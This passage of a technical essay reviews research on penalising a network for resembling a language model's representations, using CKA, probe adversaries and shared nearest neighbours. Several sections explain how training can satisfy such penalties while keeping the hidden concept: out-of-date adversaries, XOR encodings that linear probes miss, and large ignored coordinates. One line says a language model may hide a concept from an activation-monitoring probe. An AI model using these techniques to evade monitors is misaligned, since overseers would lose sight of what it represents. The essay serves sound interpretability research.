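The reverse direction is also the one the designer cares about, because the aim is to prevent translation from the network into human concepts. Suppose 12 of the 512 neurons copy language-model features about what people enjoy, while the other 500 describe crystal packing that no language-model feature predicts. The average explained variance in the original direction is only about 0.02, but a map in the reverse direction recovers those 12 features perfectly. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) also treats similarity as directional, and counts two representations as similar only if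 each can reconstruct the other.

### What happened in image classifiers

Wald and colleagues trained sequences of up to five ResNets on CIFAR-10, penalising each new network for resembling all the earlier ones. Their main results use a 34-layer ResNet, explained variance as the score, and λ = 1. They measured the similarity of the finished networks with linear CKA.

Intermediate layers easily became almost fully dissimilar, while early and late layers stayed more similar. Late layers probably have less freedom to differ because they must encode the same ten classes. The dissimilarity usually spread to neighbouring layers in the same block of the network. Similarity rose sharply after the next down-sampling layer, which reduces the resolution of the image features, but stayed lower than in ordinary networks.

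For pairs of networks, the accuracy of the second network fell from 94.7% without the penalty to between 94.3% and 94.6% with it, depending on the layer. Wald and colleagues also measured error consistency with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two networks succeed and fail together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{e_{\text{obs}}-e_{\text{exp}}}{1-e_{\text{exp}}}$$

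Here $e_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which both networks are right or both are wrong, and $e_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from their accuracies if their errors were independent. Kappa is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. It fell from 0.52 without the penalty to between 0.44 and 0.46 with it, which means the two networks shared roughly 260 errors on the 10,000 test images instead of 290. Networks with independent errors would share about 30.

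So the similarity score fell sharply with little loss of accuracy, much as it did with CKA. But kappa fell by several times the variation between runs, so the penalty also changed which images the network got wrong. This means training did not satisfy the penalty purely through changes that preserve the network's function. Wald and colleagues leave open which new features the network learned.

They also ran the experiment with two other scores: the correlation between each neuron and its prediction, and linear CKA, which needs no projection. The table gives the second network's accuracy and then kappa, both in per cent, with λ = 1. The explained variance numbers differ slightly from the main results because these are separate runs.

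| Penalised layer | Explained variance | Correlation | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4 / 45.0 | 70.0 / 20.2 | 94.5 / 46.5 |
| 3 | 94.2 / 44.9 | 94.7 / 46.9 | 94.8 / 49.3 |
| 8 | 94.3 / 43.3 | 94.9 / 47.8 | 95.0 / 49.4 |
| 13 | 93.6 / 40.2 | 94.7 / 49.4 | 94.7 / 49.8 |

The CKA penalty barely reduced accuracy and, at every layer, changed the predictions less than the penalty on explained variance did. Raising its weight to 4 made little difference. This fits the idea that training can satisfy the CKA penalty with more superficial changes, although penalties on different scores do not necessarily affect training equally strongly when their weights are equal. The correlation penalty was unstable at the first layer, where accuracy varied greatly between runs.

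A designer would probably want the network to differ from several language models at once. When Wald and colleagues trained longer sequences of networks, they joined the activations of all the earlier networks and let the projection use any of them. The later networks became more similar to each individual predecessor, apparently because they only had to differ from what the earlier networks jointly predicted.

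### Whether the networks can still be joined

Wald and colleagues also left open whether such a network can still be stitched. Stitching feeds one network's activations through a small trained layer into the later layers of another and measures how well the combination performs. If stitching still worked, a simple map could still recover the information the task needs. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) found that ordinary, independently trained networks of the same architecture can be stitched at every layer with almost no drop in performance.

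No published work seems to test whether a network trained with a similarity penalty can still be stitched to another when a linear map predicts its activations poorly. The nearest evidence is from Almudévar and Ortega, who compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 ordinary vision models. Stitched networks often kept more than 95% of the original accuracy even when a linear map reproduced the activations poorly. Stitching only has to carry over what the task needs, while reproducing the activations means matching irrelevant detail too. A penalised network could therefore score low on linear predictability and still be easy to stitch.

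But successful stitching would not prove that the two networks represent things the same way. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that a late layer of one small ResNet could often be stitched into a much earlier layer of another with high accuracy. They suggest that the stitching layer learns a different representation that happens to produce similar results, rather than matching the receiving network's own.

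### Penalising CKA between ensemble members

In the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) used a CKA penalty without an adversary to train ensembles, which are groups of networks whose features or predictions are combined. He trained the members one after another. For each batch, he picked an earlier member at random, computed linear CKA between its middle layers and those of the new network, and added the average to the loss.

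The penalty worked well in image classification. Yunis trained ensembles of ten small ResNets on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then trained a linear probe on their combined features to classify CIFAR-100, another image set with 100 classes. The probe was right 35.7% of the time when the networks had been trained with the penalty and 29.8% when they had not. The penalised networks together therefore held more information that a linear probe could read, so some of their diversity was useful.

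The same method failed in language models. Yunis trained small transformers on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. The ensemble's cross-entropy, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 7.69 with the penalty and 7.68 without it. CKA between the representations fell, but CKA between the gradients of the prediction loss remained high. These gradients describe how small changes to the activations would change the loss. Yunis concludes that the model learned to satisfy the objective without really changing its predictions. The gradient evidence is fairly indirect, because similar gradients do not prove identical predictions, but the lack of any improvement also supports this conclusion.

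His explanation is that language modelling needs much more of a network's capacity, which leaves less room for a second, truly different solution. The high dimension of the data may also have contributed. Each batch held 64 sequences, and each sequence had 196,608 activations at a layer. Murphy and colleagues' approximation gives an uncorrected CKA above 0.999 for two unrelated random matrices of this size. But Yunis also tried comparing individual tokens, which gives far more data points with far fewer dimensions, and randomly projecting the activations into a smaller space. Neither did better than an ordinary ensemble.

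Like the proposed penalty, and unlike the vision work, this experiment uses a language model as the reference. But the penalised network is also a language model and has to learn the same task, so in that respect the vision work is closer to the proposal.

Other studies also give mixed evidence on whether models with low CKA between them behave differently. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), ensembles of some fine-tuned networks improved as their members became less similar by a CKA-based measure, but vision transformers on CIFAR-100 did not follow this trend. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) concludes that selecting for low CKA does little to find models that make different errors.

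### Using a whole network as the adversary

An earlier method, ReBias, trains an entire second network as the adversary. Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, wanted image classifiers to stop relying on shortcuts, such as recognising a frog by the swamp behind it. They restricted the second network g so that it could learn little except the shortcut. For example, a network that sees only tiny patches of an image can use colour or texture but not shape. They then trained the main network f on the problem

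$$\min_f\Big\{\mathcal{L}(f)+\lambda\max_g\big(\mathrm{HSIC}(f,g)-\lambda_g\mathcal{L}(g)\big)\Big\}$$

HSIC, the measure of dependence in the numerator of CKA, uses an RBF kernel here. The main network f is trained to do the task while keeping its features independent of g's. The adversary g is trained to do the same task, which makes it learn the shortcut, while keeping its features as dependent on f's as possible.

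They tested this on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. In one version, each digit had its own colour in 99.7% of the training images, but the colours in the test set were random. An ordinary network classified 33.4% of the test images correctly, and ReBias raised this to 64.2%. When the colours matched in only 99% of the training images, ReBias gave no improvement (88.1%, against 89.1% for the ordinary network). On photographs from nine broad ImageNet classes, ReBias raised accuracy adjusted for texture from 88.8% to 90.5%.

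The digit result shows that a penalty against another network's features can change what a network relies on. The network may still represent colour, since the test measured accuracy on digits and not whether a probe could read the colour. This matters to a designer who wants no human model at all, because a network could stop relying on a human model and still contain one.

ReBias also had a more suitable reference than the proposed penalty would have. Bahng and colleagues want the second network to capture the shortcut and nothing the task needs, though they accept that this will be only roughly true. A language model's embeddings also contain chemistry, so the proposed penalty would discourage knowledge the task needs.

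Unlike CKA, HSIC can be reduced just by shrinking the features. With an RBF kernel, HSIC is exactly zero only if the two sets of features are independent, but it can be very small when they are not. If the kernel's bandwidth is fixed, dividing all of f's features by 100 makes every pair of inputs look almost identical and cuts HSIC by a factor of thousands. The final classifier can compensate by multiplying its weights by 100. Bahng and colleagues used a fixed bandwidth for the digits, but accuracy improved, which shows that training did not rely on this trick alone. For photographs and video, they set the bandwidth to the median distance between inputs, which shrinks with the features and so blocks the trick.

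### Ways out that remain

Even a fully trained linear map can miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly. Let a be +1 if people consume a substance for pleasure and −1 if they do not, and let b be +1 if the molecule has an even number of carbon atoms and −1 otherwise. Suppose b is independent of a and takes each value half the time. A network could store b and the product ab. Neither is correlated with a, so a linear map cannot recover a from them, but a later layer can recover it by multiplying them. Almudévar and Ortega prove that their similarity score never falls when the class of allowed maps grows, so representations that differ under linear maps may be equivalent under nonlinear ones. Their experiments compared only linear maps, and no one appears to have shown that a network trained against a linear adversary actually encodes information this way.

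Wald and colleagues provide better evidence that similarity can return at an unpenalised layer. In their experiments, it rose again after a down-sampling layer. They had applied the penalty at points that no skip connection bypasses, so all the information in the later layers had passed through the penalised one. The penalised layer must have carried the information that later made the networks more similar, but in a form that scored low on CKA. Some of this recovery may only reflect that both networks sort images into the same ten classes.

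Penalising more layers would make this harder, but when Wald and colleagues did so, similarity fell less than it had at a single penalised layer. They averaged the penalty over the layers, which weakened the pressure on each. In a transformer, information could also travel around a penalised component through the residual connections, but these experiments did not test that.

Training could also change the representation faster than the adversary can adapt. The official ReBias code makes one adversary update for each network update, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), so the adversary may never be fully trained. The score that Wald and colleagues used even rewards a network for changing faster than the linear map, because it counts negative explained variance, down to a limit of −1. A fully fitted linear map cannot do worse than guessing the average on the data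 used to fit it, so a negative value there means that the map is out of date or not yet fitted. If a map predicts a neuron perfectly and the network then reverses the neuron's sign and the weights that use it, the explained variance drops from 1 to −3, which the score counts as −0.95, until the map adapts. Training changes weights too gradually to reverse a neuron in one step, but a steady rotation of the features might also keep the map out of date.

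This is only a possibility, because Wald and colleagues measured the final similarity with CKA, not with a newly fitted map. A researcher could test this by freezing the trained network, fitting a new map until it stops improving, and measuring the map's explained variance on images that weren't used to train either.

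## Penalising the accuracy of a probe

A designer who can name the human concept to exclude can train a probe to predict that concept from the network's representation, and penalise the network when the probe succeeds. This penalty needs no reference embeddings, but it does need a label z for each input, such as 1 if people consume the substance for pleasure and 0 if they do not. The probe, called the adversary, predicts only this label, whereas the linear map in the previous section predicted whole activation vectors. The penalty therefore covers only the concepts for which the designer has labels. In the best-known test, on tweets, the adversary's accuracy fell to about chance, but a new probe trained on the finished network could still partly recover the concept.

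### How gradient reversal works

The method divides the network in two. An encoder h turns an input x into the representation h(x), and a second part, c, predicts the task label y from it. The adversary reads the same representation and outputs a probability that z is 1. Training then works on two losses at once:

$$\min_{\text{adv}}\; L\big(\text{adv}(h(x)),\,z\big)$$

$$\min_{h,\,c}\; L_{\text{task}}\big(c(h(x)),\,y\big)-\lambda\,L\big(\text{adv}(h(x)),\,z\big)$$

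L is the cross-entropy, which for a yes-or-no label is minus the logarithm of the probability the adversary assigns to the right answer. An adversary that always outputs 50% has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a better one has a lower loss. The minus sign in the second line means the encoder's loss falls as the adversary's loss rises.

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, found a simple way to train all the parts together. They wanted image classifiers trained on labelled synthetic pictures to work on real photographs, so they trained the encoder to hide which source a picture came from. Their gradient reversal layer, placed between the encoder and the adversary, leaves activations unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies gradients by −λ on the backward pass. One ordinary training step then improves the adversary and moves the encoder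 in the direction that makes the adversary worse.

Suppose the representation is a single number f, and the adversary's probability that z is 1 is $1/(1+e^{-wf})$. For a molecule with z = 1, let f be 0.5 and w be 2. The probability is 0.73, and the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to f is −0.54. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary training would raise f to 0.55 and make the concept easier to read. With λ = 1, the reversal layer changes the gradient to +0.54, so f falls to 0.45 and the probability to 0.71. The same step raises the adversary's weight w from 2 to 2.01, because the gradient for w is not reversed.

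If f overshoots to −0.5, the adversary's loss rises to 1.31, above the 0.69 it would get by giving each class a probability of 0.5, even though the concept is still present with its sign reversed. As with the linear map, a high loss may only mean that the adversary is out of date.

Ganin and Lempitsky state the condition that rules this out. The adversary's loss shows how far apart two groups of representations are only if the adversary is the best one possible. A longer account of the method by Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, adds that "best" depends on which classifiers are allowed. They define the distance between two groups relative to a class of classifiers $\mathcal{H}$. If the two groups are the inputs with z = 0 and those with z = 1, the distance is

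$$d_{\mathcal{H}}=2\max_{\eta\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\Pr[\eta=1\mid z=0]-\Pr[\eta=1\mid z=1]\Big|$$

Here η is a classifier that outputs 0 or 1. The distance is 2 if some classifier in the class separates the groups perfectly, and 0 if none does better than chance. If the groups are equally large and the best classifier has an error rate of ε, the distance is 2(1 − 2ε). The distance can be zero for linear classifiers but above zero for small neural networks, so the designer's result holds only for the kind of probe that the adversary represents.

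### Testing with a fresh probe

The way to check the adversary is to freeze the network after training and fit a fresh probe to its representations. Fitting this probe is easier than training the adversary, because the representations no longer change during fitting.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, made this comparison on tweets. Their encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time. It learned to predict either which kind of emoji a tweet had contained, positive or negative, or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. The concept to hide was the tweeter's race, gender or age group, each reduced to two categories. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time on every task and attribute, and knowing the task label would not help predict the attribute.

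Without an adversary, the encoders learned attributes of the tweets' authors although their training didn't require it, and probes recovered these attributes with 59.4% to 71.5% accuracy. Elazar and Goldberg then trained the encoders against an adversary with one hidden layer, whose accuracy ended within four percentage points of 50% in every case. New probes with the same architecture, trained on the same tweets, reached 56.0% to 63.1%.

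| Task and hidden attribute | Fresh probe, no adversary in training | Fresh probe, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, without and with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

The adversary therefore removed part of the probe's advantage over guessing: 59% for race in the sentiment task and 39% for race in the mention task, but only 16% for gender and 22% for age. A designer who looked only at the adversary would have concluded that it had removed nearly everything.

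Elazar and Goldberg checked whether the encoder had learned to hide race only in the tweets it was trained on. On 166,000 new tweets from the same collection, a fresh probe on the sentiment encoder predicted race correctly 59.7% of the time, more often than on the original test set. Fresh probes also did better than chance on a held-out tenth of the training tweets, so overfitting does not explain the gap.

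Rare words may explain part of it. The tweets that fresh probes consistently classified correctly contained rarer words than the tweets on which the probes disagreed. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that training updated these words' vectors too few times to remove what they reveal. A chemistry network could have a similar problem if only a few of its training molecules are recreational drugs, because the adversary would rarely penalise the features that distinguish those drugs.

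The evidence for gender and age is weaker than it first appeared. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up that Elazar co-wrote, tested the probes on tweets from other collections and on blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts. Most accuracies fell to within two percentage points of 50%, although the probe for age reached 55.1% on blogs. Probes for the encoder trained without an adversary mostly failed on the new data too. Barrett and colleagues conclude that both sets of probes had relied on patterns specific to the original sample, which came from only 436 users.

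Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, for which the original gap was clearest. The race labels were predicted from the author's location and choice of words, so race is an unusually easy attribute to read from text. Adversarial training seems to have removed some, but not all, of the information about race, while there may have been little general information about gender and age to remove. The work of Barrett and colleagues also suggests that a designer should check that a fresh probe works on inputs from a different source before treating its success as evidence of a concept.

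### Stronger adversaries

To catch what an adversary misses, Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier weights on the penalty and several adversaries at once. Each helped in some cases, but none worked reliably.

Enlarging the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units did not help hide race in the sentiment task. For gender, 8,000 units reduced the fresh probe's accuracy from 58.5% to 55.4%. For age, 500 units reduced it from 57.3% to 54.3%, but 5,000 units raised it to 60.2%, higher than with no adversary.

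Changing the weight λ had equally unpredictable effects. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 cut the accuracy for gender to 54.9%, but raising it to 3 increased the accuracy for race in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 60.2%. At λ = 5 the sentiment encoder failed to learn its task, and its accuracy stayed at 50%. In one run with λ = 2, the fresh probe for gender was right only 42.8% of the time. Elazar and Goldberg count this as leakage, since reversing the probe's answers would make them right 57.2% of the time.

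Using five adversaries with different random starting points gave the most consistent improvement. Fresh probes then reached 54.8% accuracy for race in the sentiment task, 54.1% for gender and 55.7% for age. Task accuracy fell a little further in each case, and training became less stable. With five adversaries, the main task stayed at chance for five passes through the data before it began to improve, and with ten it never improved. Combining larger adversaries, heavier weights and ensembles brought no further gain. Neither did restarting the adversary at intervals or training it for a while before its gradients reached the encoder.

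These results come from balanced data, but a human concept will often be correlated with the task. To imitate this, Elazar and Goldberg used tweets in which one racial group had written most of the positive ones and the other most of the negative ones, then tested the probes on balanced data. Without an adversary, the fresh probe was right 73.5% of the time. A single adversary reduced this to 60.6%, and five reduced it to 58.6% while sentiment accuracy dropped from 79.5% to 71.5%. Every larger adversary did worse than the original one. Training favours keeping a concept that helps with the task, so a melting-point network may keep information about human use if it also helps predict melting points.

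The same gap appears in a scientific model. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity. An adversary tried to predict the animal's sex, the tissue, the measuring equipment and the source dataset from the encoder's representation. To make the adversary strong, they updated it five times for every two updates that trained the encoder to hide these attributes. During training, the adversary's predictions became less correlated with the true attributes, which suggested that the method was working.

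Paul and colleagues then fitted a fresh logistic probe, which is linear and therefore simpler than the adversary. It still recovered the attributes better than a probe trained on shuffled labels. Its accuracy mostly fell as the penalty's weight rose, so the adversary had again removed some of the information. This setting is closer than tweets to the proposed chemistry model, because the network has a scientific task and its input is not text. But the hidden attributes strongly affect gene activity, whereas human opinions do not affect a molecule's structure.

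It is unclear whether the gap is as large in current language models. One search of arXiv found no paper from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the comparison on them, but a single search could easily miss one.

### Concepts that no one asked the network to learn

Elazar and Goldberg's encoders learned about authors while being trained to predict emojis and mentions. Song and Shmatikov call this overlearning in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019), and found it in networks for face images, photographs of places, health records and text. When they trained a network only to classify faces as male or female, a probe could identify race from its representations 62.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for always guessing the most common race. Race and gender were almost uncorrelated in the data, so the network did not need race to predict gender.

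Overlearning also occurred when the probed attribute did not vary in the training data. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then fitted probes on faces of four races. The probes identified race correctly between 60.8% and 62.0% of the time, almost as often as probes on the network trained on all four. This is a serious problem for a penalty that depends on labels, because an adversary cannot learn to detect race if every training image has the same race label. The penalty also cannot cover a human concept that is missing from the designer's list.

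Song and Shmatikov then trained networks against an adversary and tested them with a fresh probe of the same architecture as the adversary. They also tried to recover the hidden attribute with a method they call de-censoring. They trained a second network to predict the attribute, then trained a small layer to convert the first network's representation of each input into the second network's representation of the same input. Finally, they trained a probe to predict the attribute from the converted representation.

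| Task and hidden attribute | Guessing | Probe, no adversary in training | Fresh probe, after adversarial training | Probe after de-censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from faces, race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 59.4% |
| Indoor or outdoor photograph, type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 19.7% |
| Score of a review, author | 15.9% | 33.1% | 27.3% | 31.4% |

For race, de-censoring recovered about two thirds of the accuracy that the adversary had removed. The added layer receives only the censored representation, so the recovered information about each face must already have been there, in a form that the ordinary fresh probe did not learn to use. A near-chance score from a fresh probe is therefore stronger evidence that the information is gone than the same score from an adversary, but it is still only a lower limit on what someone could recover. De-censoring also translates one network's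 representation into another's, which the designer of a similarity penalty hopes to prevent.

The loss in task accuracy varied widely. In the three cases in the table, adversarial training reduced task accuracy by about one point or less. In a network that predicted the age of a tweet's author, it reduced accuracy from 76.2% to 58.0%, yet a fresh probe still identified the author 34.3% of the time, compared with 38.5% before. Increasing the adversary's weight lowered task accuracy on the tweets and one face dataset but hardly changed the probe's accuracy. On the other face dataset and the reviews, it made the probe more accurate.

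The layer at which the adversary is applied also matters. In a classifier for the gender of faces, an adversary at the last layer lowered accuracy by less than one point but had little effect on earlier layers. Song and Shmatikov could still retrain those layers on a little data to identify individual people, with better results than training from scratch. An adversary at the first layer removed this advantage throughout the network. At a moderate weight it lowered gender accuracy by 4.5 points, and at a slightly higher weight it lowered it by 45 points, to chance. Early layers hold general features that many later computations share, so removing a concept there also removes features that the task needs.

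### A concept that a linear probe cannot read

Like a linear map, a linear probe can miss a concept that the network stores nonlinearly, no matter how long the probe is trained. The earlier example, rewritten with zeros and ones, shows the effect on the adversary's loss. The variable z indicates whether people consume the substance for pleasure, and a is 1 if the molecule has an even number of carbon atoms. The two are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The network stores two values, a and a XOR z. The second is 0 if a and z are equal and 1 if they differ.

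| a | a XOR z | z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A logistic probe computes a weighted sum of the two stored numbers plus a constant, and turns this score into a probability for z. Its best possible loss here is 0.69, the same as if it ignored the representation and always answered 50%. To see why, call the second stored number b and write the score as

$$s=w_1a+w_2b+k$$

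When z is 0, the stored pair is (0, 0) or (1, 1), and when z is 1 it is (0, 1) or (1, 0). Both groups have the same average pair, (½, ½), and therefore the same average score, $\bar{s}$. The loss on one molecule is $\ln(1+e^{s})$ if z is 0 and $\ln(1+e^{-s})$ if z is 1. Both functions curve upwards, so the average loss in each group is at least the loss at the average score. The overall loss is then at least

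$$\tfrac12\ln(1+e^{\bar{s}})+\tfrac12\ln(1+e^{-\bar{s}})\;\ge\;\ln 2$$

The probe reaches this limit by setting both weights to zero. An encoder trained against a logistic adversary could thus reach the best possible value of the penalty without losing any information about z. A nonlinear probe recovers z exactly, because

$$z=a+b-2ab$$

Even a linear rule can do better than chance if the measure is accuracy. A rule that predicts z = 1 whenever a + b is greater than 0.5 has an accuracy of 75%, because it is wrong only when both stored numbers are 1. Its loss is worse than that of a constant answer, because it gives that case an even higher score than the two cases where z really is 1. For example, a logistic probe with the score 2(a + b) − 1 follows this rule and has an average loss of 1.00. Training a logistic probe in the usual way would not find the rule, but someone could pick the weights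 by hand.

The distance that Ganin and colleagues define depends on classifier accuracy, and for linear rules it equals 1 in this example, half its maximum. Judging by the adversary's loss, it would seem to be zero. The guarantee from provable linear erasure is also about loss, so a probe could beat 50% accuracy without contradicting it. Anyone who reports such a result should state both the loss and the accuracy.

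A stronger class of adversary can detect a concept hidden in this way, but it does not close the gap that Elazar and Goldberg found. Their adversary had a hidden layer and could have represented XOR, yet a fresh probe with the same architecture outperformed it, so the adversary must have fallen short because of how it was trained. Similarly, a language model trained against a probe that monitors its activations may keep the monitored concept in a form that the probe misses.

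### Whether the network uses what a probe can read

Besides missing concepts, a probe can find a concept in a representation that the network never uses to identify that concept. For example, a probe might pick out caffeine and its relatives from the features that describe ring-shaped molecules, even though the network uses those features only to predict melting points.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may rely on such features even when it doesn't need to. Suppose feature p depends only on the concept and is positive exactly when people consume the substance for pleasure. Feature m concerns hydrogen bonding, which the task needs. In borderline molecules, p is +1 or −1 and m has the same value. In clear-cut molecules, p is +3 or −3 and m is +1 or −1, with the opposite sign to p.

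A probe could classify every molecule correctly using p alone, with the nearest molecules at a distance of 1 from its boundary. But training tends to find the boundary with the widest margin. Giving p and m equal weight increases the distance to the nearest molecules to 1.41, so the probe uses both. A penalty on this probe therefore also penalises hydrogen bonding. Kumar and colleagues show that methods that use such probes to remove a concept can leave the concept in place, damage features that the task needs, or do both.

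An adversary with 50% accuracy does not prove that the network has stopped using a concept either. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which a classifier predicts a person's profession from one number that combines a profession feature and a gender feature. Two ways of combining them hold the gender adversary to 50% accuracy and allow perfect accuracy on profession. The one that uses gender has a wider margin, so training selects it and the classifier ends up depending on gender. Their proof assumes a fixed encoder and linear layers. In their experiments on text and synthetic data, adversarial training often left about as much of the concept in the representation as ordinary training did.

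A concept that the network never uses still matters to a designer who wants no human model at all, because later training could make the network use it. Song and Shmatikov tested this by retraining networks to predict the sensitive attribute, using 2% to 10% as much data as the original training. On six of seven datasets, the retrained networks did better than networks trained from scratch on the same data. A gender classifier retrained to recognise individual faces was up to 15 points more accurate than a network trained from scratch.

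To find out whether a network currently uses a concept, a researcher has to change the part of the representation that encodes it and see whether the output changes. Some methods remove the information a probe detects and measure the drop in task accuracy. Kumar and colleagues warn that this can also mislead. If the melting-point network gets worse after such a removal, it may have been using a model of human pleasure, or the removal may have also erased information about hydrogen bonding.

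## Penalising shared nearest neighbours

The designer can also penalise the network for each nearest neighbour that an input has in both the network's embeddings and the language model's. The number of shared neighbours is the score used to support the claim that vision and language models converge. It ignores exact distances, so some changes that lower CKA don't affect it. But a network could still lower it without losing any information, by adding a few large coordinates that later layers ignore.

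### Counting shared neighbours

For each input i, let $S_R(i)$ be the k inputs whose vectors lie nearest to that of i in the network, and let $S_E(i)$ be the k nearest in the reference embeddings. Huh and colleagues define the mutual nearest-neighbour score as the average overlap of the two sets:

$$s_{\text{NN}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|S_R(i)\cap S_E(i)|}{k}$$

Here is an invented case with six substances and k = 2.

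| Substance | Nearest two in the network | Nearest two in the language model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | theobromine, nicotine | theobromine, ethanol | 1/2 |
| Theobromine | caffeine, nicotine | caffeine, nicotine | 1 |
| Nicotine | caffeine, theobromine | caffeine, ethanol | 1/2 |
| Ethanol | methanol, nicotine | methanol, caffeine | 1/2 |
| Methanol | ethanol, nicotine | ethanol, table salt | 1/2 |
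| Table salt | methanol, ethanol | caffeine, ethanol | 1/2 |

The score is 0.58, only 0.18 above the 0.40 expected by chance. If the two representations were unrelated, each of the language model's two neighbours would have a 2/5 probability of being among the network's two. Gröger and colleagues prove that the chance level is always k/(N − 1), however many neurons the networks have. With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, the setting in which vision and language models reached 0.16, the chance level is just under 0.01.

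A penalty should therefore aim for the chance level, not zero. In a batch of 128 molecules with k = 10, the chance level is 0.08. A network could score zero on new molecules only by systematically avoiding the language model's neighbours, which would require it to carry information about which molecules those are.

Huh and colleagues preferred this score to CKA because CKA showed only a very weak trend towards convergence in their early tests. CKA also depends on how dissimilar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and they doubted that this matters.

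### Making the score trainable

Gradient descent cannot train against the score directly, because the score's gradient is zero nearly everywhere. A tiny change to the weights moves every vector slightly but almost never changes which inputs are among the nearest k. When one input does replace another in that set, the score jumps.

A smooth substitute lets inputs count as partial neighbours. Let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between inputs i and j in the network, and let $r_i$ be halfway between the distances from i to its k-th and (k + 1)-th nearest inputs. One possible score is

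$$\tilde{s}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in S_E(i)}\frac{1}{1+e^{(d_{ij}-r_i)/T}}$$

The language model's list of neighbours can stay fixed, because the model does not change during training. A neighbour on that list counts as half a shared neighbour if it lies exactly on the boundary $r_i$, and as 0.27 if it lies T further out. As T shrinks towards zero, the formula becomes the original score, and the gradient disappears again for all pairs except those at the boundary.

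This version rewards the network for moving the language model's neighbours just outside the boundary. If all ten molecules moved to places 11 to 20, the score at k = 10 would be zero, although they would all still be among the network's nearest twenty. A designer should therefore test the finished network at several values of k.

Another way to get a gradient is to weight each shared neighbour by how well the two representations agree on its distance. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, use such a weight to compare models, though not to train them:

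$$w_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde{d}^{R}_{ij}-\log \tilde{d}^{E}_{ij}|}{\tau}\right)$$

The tildes mean that each distance is relative to the 90th percentile of distances in its own representation. The number τ sets how strict the comparison is. At τ = 1, a shared neighbour whose two distances differ by 5% keeps 95% of its weight, but at τ = 0.01 it keeps less than 1%. A penalty with the stricter setting would be easy to satisfy, because small changes in distance would bring it close to zero without changing any neighbours.

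### Adding coordinates that the next layer ignores

Suppose the melting-point network represents each molecule by a vector h. Now add a few coordinates c that depend only on the order in which the input file lists the atoms, which has no bearing on the melting point, and multiply them by a large number M. The squared distance between two molecules becomes

$$\|h_i-h_j\|^2+M^2\|c_i-c_j\|^2$$

For example, suppose caffeine is at distance 1 from theobromine and 5 from table salt in the original coordinates. If the added coordinates separate caffeine from theobromine by 20 and from table salt by 2, the total distances are 20.0 and 5.4, so table salt is now nearer. If M is large enough, the added coordinates determine every neighbour. The language model's description of caffeine does not depend on the order of atoms in a file, so the overlap falls to about chance.

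The next layer gives the added coordinates zero weight, so adding them doesn't change the network's output for any input. The original coordinates are also unchanged, so a linear map that translated h into the reference embeddings, or a linear probe for whether people consume the substance for pleasure, works as before if it also gives the added coordinates zero weight.

Researchers usually scale every vector to unit length before finding neighbours, and this blocks the simplest version, which adds a single huge coordinate. After scaling, that coordinate would be very close to +1 or −1 for every molecule, and the remaining differences would again come largely from h. Adding two coordinates that place each molecule on a large circle avoids this problem, because the molecules' vectors still point in different directions after scaling.

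This construction is theoretical, and training may not find it. But a few large coordinates do seem to affect neighbour scores in real language models. Transformers tend to develop a few features with extreme values, so Huh and colleagues cut off all values above the 95th percentile before computing neighbours. Shi and colleagues compared scores with and without this step for the BLOOMZ family of language models, using layers halfway through each network. Larger language models shared more neighbours with vision models with the cut-off (an average rank correlation of 0.84 between size and score), but fewer without it (−0.92).

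The cut-off would also limit a network that used one or two huge coordinates to satisfy the penalty. It would work less well if training spread the irrelevant detail over many neurons, because the 95th percentile would then rise too. A better check is to fit the finished network to the reference embeddings with a linear map, which can give the added coordinates zero weight.

### Identical neighbours with a low CKA

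A network can also satisfy a CKA penalty while keeping exactly the same neighbours as the language model. Shi and colleagues prove this with a function that bends all the distances but keeps their order. Let the reference embeddings have unit length, and let D be the squared distance between two of them. Suppose the network places the same two inputs at a squared distance of

$$D'=2-2e^{-\beta D/2}$$

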